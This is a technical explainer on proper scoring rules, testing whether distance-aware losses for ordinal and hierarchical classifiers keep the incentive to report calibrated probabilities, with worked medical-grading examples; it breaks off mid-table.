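# Do distance-aware training losses preserve a model's incentive to report honest uncertainty?

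## What an honest report is and why developers change the loss

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might grade disease from a photograph of a retina. Most neural network classifiers return a probability for every class. Developers train them with a loss, which is a formula that calculates a penalty from those probabilities and the correct answer. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the average penalty. Language models learn the same way, with the next token (a word or word fragment) as the class.

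The standard loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Developers in several fields find this too crude, because some wrong answers are worse than others. They replace it with distance-aware losses, which penalise a wrong answer more the further it is from the truth. The distance may be the number of steps on a severity scale, the length of a path through a tree of categories or the difference between two numbers.

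Switching to a distance-aware loss can train a model away from honest uncertainty, even if nobody intends it. A loss determines which probabilities have the lowest average penalty, and under some distance-aware losses those probabilities don't match how often each answer is correct. The term "honest" comes from the study of human forecasters. For a neural network, it means that the probabilities match these frequencies as far as the model's information allows, and it implies nothing about motives.

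### From scores to a report

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A grader with three ordered levels might score mild 2, moderate 1 and severe 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). A language model does the same calculation over its whole vocabulary for every token it produces.

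This output distribution is the report, $p$. The true distribution, $q$, is how often each level is correct for inputs like this one. Two patients with near-identical scans can have different diagnoses, so $q$ is often spread over several levels. Nobody observes $q$ directly. A training label records a single answer, usually as a one-hot label such as (0, 1, 0) for a moderate case. But if 70% of similar scans carry the label "mild", the penalties pile up in that proportion, and what matters for training is the expected loss

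$$L(p,q) = \sum_k q_k\,\ell(p,k),$$

where $\ell(p,k)$ is the penalty when answer $k$ is correct. The optimal report is whichever $p$ makes this smallest. As Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, set out, developers minimise the average loss on their data as a stand-in for the expected loss. So training pulls the model towards the optimal report, though with limited data it may never get there.

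### Proper and strictly proper losses

A loss is proper if the honest report, $p = q$, is always among the optimal reports, whatever $q$ happens to be. It is strictly proper if the honest report is always the only optimal one. The idea is older than neural networks. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a way of scoring forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not play. John McCarthy, better known for designing the Lisp programming language, stated the condition clearly in 1956. A forecaster who believes $q$ and pays a strictly proper penalty loses, on average, by announcing anything else. Waghmare and Ziegel also give the version that matters for training: a loss is proper exactly when, for every possible relation between inputs and outcomes, reporting the true distribution at each input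 minimises the expected loss. (Most of this literature uses the term "scoring rule" for a loss, and some of it, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, flips the sign so that higher is better.)

Cross-entropy and the Brier score are the two standard examples. With $y$ for the one-hot label, they are

$$\ell_{CE}(p,k) = -\log p_k, \qquad \ell_{Brier}(p,k) = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

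Suppose the model reports (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the case turns out mild, the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.7, about 0.36, and the Brier score is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the case turns out severe, the losses are 2.30 and 1.34. When the report is honest, $q$ is also (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the expected losses are 0.80 and 0.46. If the model exaggerates its report to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) while $q$ stays the same, it does better on the 70% of cases that are mild but much worse on the rest, and the expected losses rise to 0.97 and 0.525.

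This is no accident of the numbers. Expanding the square shows that the expected Brier score equals $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2 + 1 - \sum_i q_i^2$. The report enters only through the first sum, which is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. For cross-entropy the extra cost of a misreport is $\sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also vanishes only at $p = q$. (Both are Bregman divergences, gaps between a convex function and its tangent plane.)

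Whether a loss is proper depends on its average over possible outcomes, so checking its value against a single label is not enough. *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023) correctly concludes that the Brier score is proper, but the reason it gives, that the score is never negative and falls to zero when the report equals the label, does not establish this. The loss $1 - p_k$ also meets both conditions, yet with $q$ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) its expected value is 0.46 for the honest report and 0.30 for complete certainty in "mild", so feigning certainty gives a lower expected loss.

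A loss can be proper without being strictly proper. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the zero-one score, which counts only whether the most probable class was correct, as a case of this. In the example, every report that gives "mild" the highest probability has an expected loss of 0.3, so the loss does not penalise a model for reporting 99% instead of 70%.

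### What cross-entropy ignores

In an example from Galdran, the correct answer is "mild", the first of three levels. The report (1/4, 3/4, 0) puts most of its probability on the neighbouring level, while (1/4, 0, 3/4) puts most on the far end of the scale. Cross-entropy is ln 4, about 1.39, for both, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct answer. The Brier score also uses the other probabilities, but not their order, so it is 1.125 for both.

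Hou, Yu and Samaras (2016), in *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks*, made the same complaint about estimating age from faces. If two networks both assign a probability of 0.1 to "adult" for an adult's face, their cross-entropy is identical, even if one rates "baby" most likely and the other "teen". The gradient, which training uses to adjust the network, doesn't depend on the order of the classes either. Each step raises the score of the correct class and lowers the score of each wrong class in proportion to its current probability, however far that class is from the correct one.

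The most pressing cases are in medicine. *DOSE* (2026), a paper on grading severity, observes that mistaking mild disease for moderate rarely changes treatment, while mistaking it for severe often does. The direction of the error can matter too. In *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications*, Dvora, Haba and Singer (2026) regard calling a severe case healthy as worse than calling a mild case severe, because the first delays treatment and the second leads to unnecessary interventions. One of their illustrative tables, with five grades, sets a penalty of 20 for calling the worst grade the best and 10 for the reverse.

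Ratings, such as credit scores that run from poor to excellent or evaluations of employees, have the same structure. Numbers pose a problem because a language model treats the digits as unrelated symbols. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (2026) notes that cross-entropy does not distinguish among the wrong numeric tokens, so if the correct token is 7, an 8 is as bad as a 1.

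When classes form a hierarchy, the distance between two classes can be measured by how far up they first share an ancestor. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, give the example of a self-driving car that does little harm by mistaking a lamppost for a tree but could cause a disaster by mistaking a pedestrian for one. They used this distance to measure the mistakes of well-known image classifiers and found that years of progress had reduced the number of errors but barely changed their severity. The organisers of the ImageNet contest had dropped their hierarchical error measure because it ranked the entries in the same order as the plain error rate.

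Cross-entropy still rewards honest probabilities. If similar scans often receive neighbouring grades, $q$ already reflects that, and so does an honest report. The complaint is about which mistakes a model should make when it has limited data and will make some anyway.

### Who needs the probabilities to stay honest

The right response to a classifier's output often depends on more than the top class. In Galdran's example, a doctor may order further tests when the probability of disease is 45%, even though the classifier would predict "healthy". Suppose that missing a severe case is 20 times as bad as ordering an extra test. If the test reliably finds such cases, it is worth ordering whenever the probability of "severe" exceeds 5%. Now suppose that changing the loss moves the report from an honest (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.38, 0.02), where the last number is the probability of "severe". The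 top class and its probability stay the same, but the patient no longer gets the test because the probability of "severe" has fallen below 5%.

Overseers also use probabilities to let a system handle confident cases and send the others to a person. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and passing the case on carries a penalty of $c$, the best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to answer only when the top probability exceeds $1 - c$. With $c$ = 0.2, the example value in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8. If the model reports 0.85 when the true probability is 0.7, the system answers and incurs an average penalty of 0.3, when passing the case on would have incurred only 0.2. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the derivation of Chow's rule assumes the confidence scores are the true probabilities,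 and that the rule is not appropriate when they are inexact.

Once $c$ is fixed, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. At $c$ = 0.2, for example, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* uses this to avoid estimating the probabilities at all. That suits a developer who knows the cost in advance and will never change it, but an overseer who adjusts the threshold later, or who serves users with different costs, needs the probabilities themselves.

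### Calibration and the two kinds of confidence

Since $q$ is out of sight, what people can check is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If ten predictions each carry a confidence of 0.7 and seven are correct, they are perfectly calibrated. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size $n_b$:

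$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.09.

A low ECE is much weaker evidence than it looks. Lane points out that if 60% of cases belong to one class, a model that answers "60%" every time gets a perfect score without using the input. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and for the same model it shrinks as the test set grows. A more serious weakness for distance-aware losses is that standard ECE measures only the top class. Moving the patient's 8 points of probability from "severe" to "moderate" would not change it. Full multiclass calibration requires the whole vector of probabilities to be right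 at once, and Lane singles it out for safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome can have severe consequences. But it is much harder to measure, because most bins would be empty.

A language model can express confidence in two ways, and it is not obvious which one to check. Logit-level confidence is the probability that the model computes for an answer, read from its output layer. Verbalized confidence is what the model writes, such as "80%". A written "95" is a string of tokens, and *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) observes that it discards the probabilities the model gave to other digits.

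Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that either verbalized or logit-level confidence can be well calibrated while the other is not, and users see only the text. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found an ECE of 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. An answer also has no single logit-level confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them, and the average token confidence went from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed which kind of confidence had the lower ECE. Developers seldom publish the calibration of either kind. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense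 checked the reports for nine recent model families and found that none included it.

### The split case and the flat case

Two true distributions $q$ over mild, moderate and severe help show what a loss rewards. In the split case, $q$ is (1/2, 0, 1/2) because the shadow on the scan is either a harmless scar or an advanced tumour. In the flat case, $q$ is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) because the scan doesn't help distinguish between the three. Both distributions are symmetric around "moderate", so a loss that favours safe answers in the middle will make reporting "moderate" attractive, even though that answer is never correct in the split case.

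The strictly proper losses favor the honest report in both cases. In the split case, the honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.5, while certainty in "moderate" scores 2. In the flat case, the scores are 0.67 and 1.33. Under cross-entropy, certainty in "moderate" has an infinite expected loss in both cases.

Haas and Hüllermeier argue that we can't always assume severity data have a single peak, so split beliefs shouldn't be dismissed as a curiosity. They use a distinction from the statistician J. A. Anderson. The assumption is reasonable for age bands, which divide a continuous quantity, but it seems arbitrary for grades that record an assessor's judgement.

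The flat case, where all three levels are equally likely, also shows how a distance-aware loss can go wrong. Suppose the penalty is the average distance from the correct level, weighted by the reported probabilities. The honest flat report then has an expected loss of 8/9, while reporting "moderate" with certainty has an expected loss of 2/3. Training on that penalty pushes a model with no information about the patient towards complete confidence in "moderate".

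## Testing whether a loss is strictly proper

The average-distance penalty fails even in the flat case. Other losses fail only for some true distributions, and trying examples cannot rule out such failures. The test below uses the loss's formula instead, and for most losses it takes a few lines of algebra. It first checks the gradient of the expected loss, then the shape of the surface formed by the expected loss of an honest report.

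It helps to simplify the formula first. *The geometry of proper scoring rules* explains that multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the correct answer, doesn't change the optimal reports. So it makes no difference whether a developer sums or averages the Brier score over the classes, or whether a perfect prediction has a loss of zero.

### The gradient check

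Write out the expected loss $L(p,q)$, differentiate it with respect to each $p_i$ while holding $q$ fixed, and then set $p = q$. If the loss is proper, the result is the same number for every class. The reason is that probabilities sum to one, so a model can raise one only by lowering another. Moving a small amount $\varepsilon$ from class $i$ to class $j$ changes the expected loss by about

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\right).$$

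If the two derivatives differ at the honest report, a small move in one direction lowers the expected loss, so honesty is not optimal. *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Williamson, Vernet and Reid, 2016) derives this condition for proper losses with any number of classes.

When $p = q$, the derivative for cross-entropy, $-q_i/p_i$, is −1 for every class, and the derivative for the Brier score, $2(p_i - q_i)$, is 0 for every class. For the loss $1 - p_k$, the derivative is $-q_i$, which doesn't depend on $p$. With $q$ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), its values are −0.7, −0.2 and −0.1, so moving probability towards "mild" always lowers the expected loss.

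A loss has to pass the check for every $q$. Under the average-distance penalty, the derivative for each level is the expected distance from that level to the correct one. In the split case this is 1 for all three levels, so the penalty passes. In the flat case it is 1, 2/3 and 1, so the penalty fails.

The rule also needs relaxing when $q$ contains a zero, because probability can then move into that class but not out of it. The derivative for the empty class only has to be at least as high as the others. Cross-entropy has derivatives of −1, 0 and −1 in the split case, and the honest report is still the best one. (Logarithms cause trouble at the edge anyway. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) restricts its results for cross-entropy to reports that give every class some probability.)

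Passing the gradient check is necessary but not sufficient, since the derivatives are also equal at a maximum. The Brier score with its sign flipped passes for every $q$, yet the honest report is the worst one under that loss. For many losses, it is enough to check convexity as well. If $L(p,q)$ is convex in $p$, any report that passes the gradient check is a global minimum, and if it is strictly convex, there is only one. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) uses this argument for the two-class Brier score, whose second derivative is 2 for every $q$.

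### The expected loss of honesty

For losses that aren't convex, and to find out how much a misreport costs, we need the function

$$H(q) = L(q,q),$$

the expected loss of an honest report. It is often called the entropy, because under cross-entropy it is Shannon's entropy, $-\sum_i q_i \log q_i$. For the Brier score it is $1 - \sum_i q_i^2$.

If a loss is proper, $H$ is concave, like a dome. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof, and an example shows the intuition. Suppose half of a set of scans come from a hospital where the true distribution is $a$ and half from one where it is $b$. A model that can't tell the hospitals apart honestly reports the equal mixture of $a$ and $b$ for every scan. A model that can tell them apart honestly reports $a$ for scans from the first and $b$ for scans from the second. Under a proper loss, the better-informed model can't do worse on average, so $H$ at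 the mixture is at least the average of $H(a)$ and $H(b)$, as concavity requires.

A concave $H$ doesn't make a loss proper, though. The loss $1 - p_k$ has exactly the same $H$ as the Brier score, which is why both came to 0.46 for the honest report (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, point out the two-class version of this coincidence. The loss also has to be built from the tangent planes of $H$. This is the content of a theorem that McCarthy stated in 1956, Savage developed in 1971 and Gneiting and Raftery proved in a general form. A loss is proper if and only if there is a concave function $H$ such that

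$$\ell(p,k) = H(p) + h(p)\cdot(e_k - p),$$

where $e_k$ is the one-hot vector for answer $k$ and $h(p)$ is a supergradient of $H$ at $p$. A supergradient is a vector for which $H(p) + h(p)\cdot(q-p) \ge H(q)$ for every $q$. Where $H$ is smooth, this is just the gradient. The loss is strictly proper if and only if $H$ is strictly concave. (The theorem assumes that losses are finite, except that a loss may be infinite when the report gave the correct answer no probability, so it covers cross-entropy. Gneiting and Raftery work with rewards, so their function is convex.)

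*Composite Binary Losses* (2009) draws this picture for two classes, where it is easiest to see. Let $q$ be the probability of disease. For the Brier score, $H$ is the curve $2q(1-q)$, which rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0. The tangent to the curve at 0.7 gives the losses for a report of 0.7. Its height at $q = 1$ is 0.18, the Brier loss if the patient is ill, and its height at $q = 0$ is 0.98, the loss if the patient is healthy.

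For the same report, the loss $1 - p_k$ is 0.3 or 0.7, depending on the outcome. The line between those values also meets the curve at 0.7, but it crosses the curve instead of only touching it. For some true probabilities below 0.7, the line is lower than the curve, so reporting 0.7 has a lower expected loss than reporting honestly. If the true probability is 0.6, for example, the expected loss is 0.46 for reporting 0.7 and 0.48 for reporting 0.6.

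Averaging the formula over the possible answers gives $L(p,q) = H(p) + h(p)\cdot(q-p)$, which is the height at $q$ of the plane that touches the dome at $p$. An honest report, $p = q$, gives $H(q)$, the height of the dome at $q$. The plane is never below the dome, so the honest report is always among the best. If the dome has no flat parts, the plane touches it only at $p$, so the honest report is the only best one.

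Conversely, the expected loss of any fixed report is linear in $q$, so its graph is a plane. If the loss is proper, $H$ is the lowest of these planes at every point, which makes it concave. Each plane is tangent to $H$ at its own report, because it touches $H$ there and lies on or above it everywhere else.

For smooth losses the gradient check has already done half of this work. The product rule gives

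$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial q_i} = \ell(q,i) + \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}\right|_{p=q}.$$

If the last term is the same for every class, the gradient of $H$ is the list of losses with the same constant added to each entry. The constant cancels in the theorem's formula because the entries of $e_k - p$ sum to zero, so the formula gives back $\ell$. A smooth loss that passes the gradient check for every $q$ is therefore strictly proper exactly when $H$ is strictly concave. The sign-flipped Brier score passes the check but is not strictly proper, because its $H$ is convex.

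### What a misreport costs

Subtracting the honest expected loss from that of the report $p$ gives the cost of misreporting:

$$D(p,q) = H(p) + h(p)\cdot(q-p) - H(q).$$

This gap between a tangent plane and the surface is a Bregman divergence, generated by the convex function $-H$. The name comes from a 1967 paper, but Ziegel (2025) notes in *Proper scoring rules* that McCarthy had the idea about ten years earlier.

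For the Brier score, $h(p) = -2p$, and the formula gives the squared Euclidean distance found earlier. For cross-entropy, $h_i(p) = -\log p_i - 1$, and the formula gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

An honest report can have only a slightly lower expected loss than an altered one. For the patient discussed earlier, changing the honest report of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.38, 0.02) raises the expected loss by 0.013 under the Brier score and 0.09 under cross-entropy. The increase is larger under cross-entropy because the entropy curve bends much more sharply where a probability is close to zero. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that proper losses can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A developer can't use the test to choose between strictly proper losses, and the choice may matter a good deal for rare, dangerous outcomes.

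### Quick rejections and a numerical check

A loss that is linear in $p$ is never strictly proper, so it doesn't need the full test. The expected loss is an average of fixed values, one for each class, weighted by $p$, so the model can always minimize it by putting all its probability on the class with the lowest value. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) cites the theorem from linear programming behind this, that a linear function over a shape with flat sides always has an optimum at a corner, and here the corners are the reports of complete certainty.

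A loss that depends only on a summary of the report isn't strictly proper either, because different reports with the same summary get the same penalty. The zero-one score, for example, depends only on the top class, and its $H$ is $1 - \max_i q_i$, which is concave but piecewise linear. The squared difference between the outcome and the mean of the report depends only on that mean, and Gneiting and Raftery list it as proper but not strictly proper. It gives the split case and the flat case the same penalty because both have their mean at "moderate".

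Many distance-aware losses add a distance penalty to cross-entropy. Gradients add, and cross-entropy contributes −1 for every class, so the combined loss passes the gradient check only if the penalty passes by itself. If the penalty fails, adding cross-entropy may reduce the distortion but never removes it.

When the algebra is difficult, a computer can search for counterexamples. For three classes, it can test the 91 distributions whose probabilities are multiples of 1/12, which include the split and flat cases. It computes the expected loss of each of these as a report when each is the true distribution $q$, counting zero times infinity as zero, which gives 8,281 values. If, for any $q$, a dishonest report has a lower expected loss than the honest one by more than rounding error, the loss is improper. If a dishonest report ties with the honest one, the loss is not strictly proper.

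Suppose a developer uses cross-entropy but counts severe cases double. In the flat case, the grid search finds that (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) has a lower expected loss than the honest report. If severe cases count only 1.05 times as much, the search finds no problem in the flat case, because the best report is much closer to the honest one than to any other point on the grid. The gradient check still detects the distortion, because the derivatives are unequal (−1, −1 and −1.05). A clean grid search is therefore decent evidence that a loss has no large distortion, but it can miss small ones.

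### Why two classes are too few

Testing how distance affects a loss requires at least three classes. Two classes make the test easier, since it involves only one probability and one derivative, but there is then only one possible distance between a wrong answer and the right one. For example, the ranked probability score, the subject of the next section, reduces to the Brier score with two classes, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes.

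A loss can also be strictly proper with two classes and improper with three. An example is $(1 - p_k)^2$, the squared error on the correct class alone, which is half the Brier score when there are two classes. With three classes, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to $p_i$ at the honest report is $-2q_i(1-q_i)$. For $q$ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the derivatives are −0.42, −0.32 and −0.18. Because they are unequal, the honest report is not optimal. The optimal report is (7/9, 2/9, 0), with an expected loss of 0.256 against 0.272 for honesty. A developer who tested this loss only on "ill" versus "healthy" would approve it. With three grades of disease, it would train the model to report no chance of severe disease when the true chance is 10%.

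Every two-class proper loss is a weighted mixture of simple decision problems, each with its own threshold. An earlier conference paper, also titled *Composite Multiclass Losses* (Vernet, Reid and Williamson, 2011), showed that this representation does not extend to more than two classes.

### Distortions that can and cannot be undone

An improper loss still has an optimal report, and training pulls the model towards it. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* describes this as a transformation in which, with unlimited data, the classifier converges to $T(q)$ instead of the true distribution $q$. If $T$ is one-to-one, the failure is recoverable, because anyone who knows the loss can work back from the report to $q$. The failure is lossy when $T$ sends different true distributions to the same report.

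When a strictly proper loss is weighted by the correct answer, the model's honest probabilities can still be recovered from its report. Brehmer and Gneiting give an optimal report proportional to $w_i q_i$, where $q_i$ is the model's honest probability for answer $i$ and $w_i$ is that answer's weight. With $q$ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a weight of 5 on the third answer (the severe case) and 1 on the others, the model learns to report about (0.50, 0.14, 0.36). Dividing each reported probability by its weight and rescaling gives back $q$, but an overseer who doesn't know about the weights will read a 10% risk as 36%.

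The squared error on the correct class is partly lossy. With $q$ = (0.77, 0.22, 0.01), the optimal report is again (7/9, 2/9, 0), so a patient with a 1% chance of severe disease gets the same report as one with a 10% chance. If the optimal report gives every class some probability, $q$ can be recovered from it, because $q_i$ is proportional to $1/(1-p_i)$. Information is lost only when the optimal report gives some class zero probability, which unfortunately tends to happen to small risks.

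Another example from Brehmer and Gneiting shows how a single parameter can move a loss from one group to the other. At each boundary between neighbouring grades, take the reported probability that the case falls at or below the boundary, subtract 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, raise the size of the difference to a power $\alpha$, and add up the results. With $\alpha = 2$ honesty is optimal. For other values above 1, the optimal report changes the odds at each boundary:

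$$\text{reported odds} = (\text{true odds})^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

When the true probability of "severe" is 10%, the odds of being below it are 9 to 1. With $\alpha = 3$, the reported odds are 3 to 1, so the model reports a 25% chance of severe disease. With $\alpha = 1.5$, they are 81 to 1, and it reports about 1.2%. The true probability can be recovered from either report. At $\alpha = 1$ or below, the optimal report puts all its probability on the median grade, so nothing else about $q$ can be recovered.

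With $\alpha = 1.1$ the transformation is still one-to-one, but it turns odds of 9 to 1 into about 3.5 billion to 1. No trained network is accurate enough at that scale for anyone to undo the transformation, so the original odds may be recoverable in theory but not in practice.

### Properization

Brehmer and Gneiting's main result is that nearly any improper loss has a proper version. Let $p^*$ be an optimal report under the loss $\ell$ when the true distribution is $p$. Then define

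$$\ell^*(p,k) = \ell(p^*,k).$$

They call this properization. The new loss applies the best distortion itself, so the model has nothing to gain by distorting its report first. To prove this, suppose the truth is $q$. An honest report then has expected loss $L(q^*,q)$, and any other report $p$ has expected loss $L(p^*,q)$, which can't be smaller because $q^*$ was chosen to minimize the expected loss under $q$. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same argument for any decision problem, with an action in place of the distorted report.

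An optimal report has to exist, and for continuous outcomes it may not. In Brehmer and Gneiting's example, the loss is the squared error divided by the reported variance, so a forecaster can always lower the expected loss by reporting a larger variance. This is rarely a problem with a fixed list of classes, where a continuous loss that is finite for every report always has a minimum.

Properizing a recoverable loss gives a strictly proper one. For the weighted cross-entropy, the result is

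$$\ell^*(p,k) = -w_k \log\frac{w_k p_k}{\sum_i w_i p_i},$$

which keeps the extra emphasis on severe cases and makes the honest report the only best one, as long as every weight is positive. Training on the original loss and dividing out the weights afterwards has the same optimum.

Properization helps much less with a lossy failure. The optimal report under $1 - p_k$ is certainty in the most probable class, so its properized version is the zero-one score, which is proper but not strictly proper. Adding distances doesn't make it strictly proper. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) describes how to turn any table of penalties into a proper loss. The method finds the decision with the lowest expected penalty under the report, then uses that decision's penalty given the true answer as the loss. All reports that lead to the same decision therefore get the same loss. If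 the penalties count steps on the severity scale, the flat report and complete certainty in "moderate" both lead to the decision "moderate", so the loss doesn't favour the honest one. A developer who reads that a loss is "proper by construction" should therefore check whether it is strictly proper.

### A definition that covers only certain cases

Published judgments about whether a loss is proper aren't always reliable. *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification* (Kasa, Goel and colleagues, 2024) compares eight methods for tasks such as predicting star ratings from reviews, and rates each on whether it is a proper scoring rule. The paper calls a loss proper if it is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the one-hot label. For most of the losses, its proof inserts the label as the prediction and checks that the loss is zero.

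| Method | Proper, by their definition | Convex | Sensitivity to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | yes | yes | low |
| Ordinal log loss | yes | yes | high |
| Multi-task log loss (cross-entropy plus ordinal log loss) | yes | yes | high |
| Cross-entropy with soft labels | no | yes | low |
| "EMD" (squared differences of cumulative probabilities) | yes | yes | low |
| CORAL | yes | yes | low |
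| VS-SL | no | no | low |
| Weighted kappa loss | yes | no | low |

The definition leaves out the expectation over $q$, so it applies the real condition only where $q$ is one-hot, meaning that inputs like this one always have the same answer. With three classes, that covers only the three corners of the triangle of possible beliefs. The loss $1 - p_k$ and the average-distance penalty both meet the definition, although they train a model to report full certainty even when $q$ is spread over several classes. Galdran's argument for the Brier score had the same gap, although its conclusion was correct.

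A proper loss must also pass at those three points, so a "no" in the table can still show that a loss is improper. Soft labels are improper because the optimal report gives some probability to "moderate" even when a case is certainly mild. A "yes" isn't enough to show that a loss is proper. It is correct for "EMD", for reasons given in the next section, but wrong for ordinal log loss, which penalises probability on wrong classes more the further away they are. In the flat case, with the penalty growing in proportion to distance, the derivatives of ordinal log loss are 1.5, 1 and 1.5, and they would have to be equal for the honest report to be optimal. Multi-task log loss is improper too, because adding cross-entropy can't make those derivatives equal. Weighted kappa doesn't fit the definition, because it is a ratio calculated over a whole set of predictions and has no separate penalty for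 each case.

The mistake matters to anyone who uses the table to choose a loss, because Kasa and colleagues also say that proper losses help to produce well-calibrated probabilities. Their comparison of the losses wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because all four of its metrics (F1, mean squared error, mean absolute error and off-by-one accuracy) depend only on the predicted label.

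## Ordered classes and the ranked probability score

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Epstein devised the ranked probability score (RPS), a strictly proper loss that counts distance between ordered classes, such as disease grades or star ratings. It scores a report as a series of yes-or-no forecasts, one for each boundary between neighbouring grades, about whether the case falls below that boundary.

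Let $P_j = p_1 + \dots + p_j$ be the reported probability of grade $j$ or lower. With $K$ grades and correct grade $k$, the score is

$$RPS(p,k) = \sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\bigl(P_j - \mathbb{1}[k \le j]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[k \le j]$ is 1 if the correct grade is at or below boundary $j$ and 0 otherwise. Many papers divide the sum by $K-1$ to keep it between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the optimal report.

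Cross-entropy and the Brier score could not separate the reports (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/4, 0, 3/4) when "mild" was correct. The RPS can. The cumulative probabilities at the two boundaries should both be 1. They are (1/4, 1) for the first report, which is wrong at one boundary and scores 9/16, and (1/4, 1/4) for the second, which is wrong at both and scores 9/8. (Galdran prints 1/8 and 1/4 for these after dividing by two, but the formula gives 9/32 and 9/16.)

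Forecasters have used the score for decades. Machine-learning researchers only recently began to treat it as a sound way to evaluate ordinal classifiers, according to Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*. Some of them had been using the same formula under the name "squared EMD", which Haas and Hüllermeier list among the losses that give "the wrong incentive". The proof below shows that this one doesn't. (It is also a kernel score, a family that Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, extend to other distances.)

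### Why only the honest report is optimal

Let $Q_j$ be the true probability of grade $j$ or lower. The expected squared error at boundary $j$ is

$$Q_j(1-P_j)^2 + (1-Q_j)P_j^2 = (P_j - Q_j)^2 + Q_j(1-Q_j).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so when we sum over the boundaries, the report affects the expected loss only through $\sum_j (P_j - Q_j)^2$. This sum is zero when every cumulative probability is right and positive otherwise. The cumulative probabilities determine the distribution, because $p_j = P_j - P_{j-1}$, so only the honest report gets them all right. The RPS is therefore strictly proper. Haas and colleagues credit this result to Allan Murphy, who published it in the same year as Epstein's paper.

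In the flat case, the honest report has an expected RPS of 4/9, compared with 2/3 for certainty in "moderate". In the split case, the values are 1/2 and 1. Although the RPS accounts for the distance between classes, a model can't lower its expected loss by shifting probability from its honest report toward the middle class.

The sum $\sum_j (P_j - Q_j)^2$ is also the increase in expected loss from a misreport, and it can be small. For the patient whose report moved from an honest (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.38, 0.02), only the second cumulative probability changes, from 0.9 to 0.98. This raises the expected loss by 0.0064, half the increase under the Brier score and about a fourteenth of the increase under cross-entropy. So the RPS keeps the incentive to report a small risk of severe disease, but the incentive is weak.

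### Does switching probabilities leave the score unchanged?

In *Deep and Interpretable Regression Models for Ordinal Outcomes*, Kook, Herzog and colleagues (2020) use the same argument to prove that the RPS is proper. But they deny that it is strictly proper, arguing that one can switch individual probabilities without changing the overall sum.

Such ties do occur for single outcomes. Suppose a model's honest report is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and someone switches the first and last probabilities:

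| Correct grade | RPS of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | RPS of (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Severe | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| Expected, if q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.30 | 1.02 |

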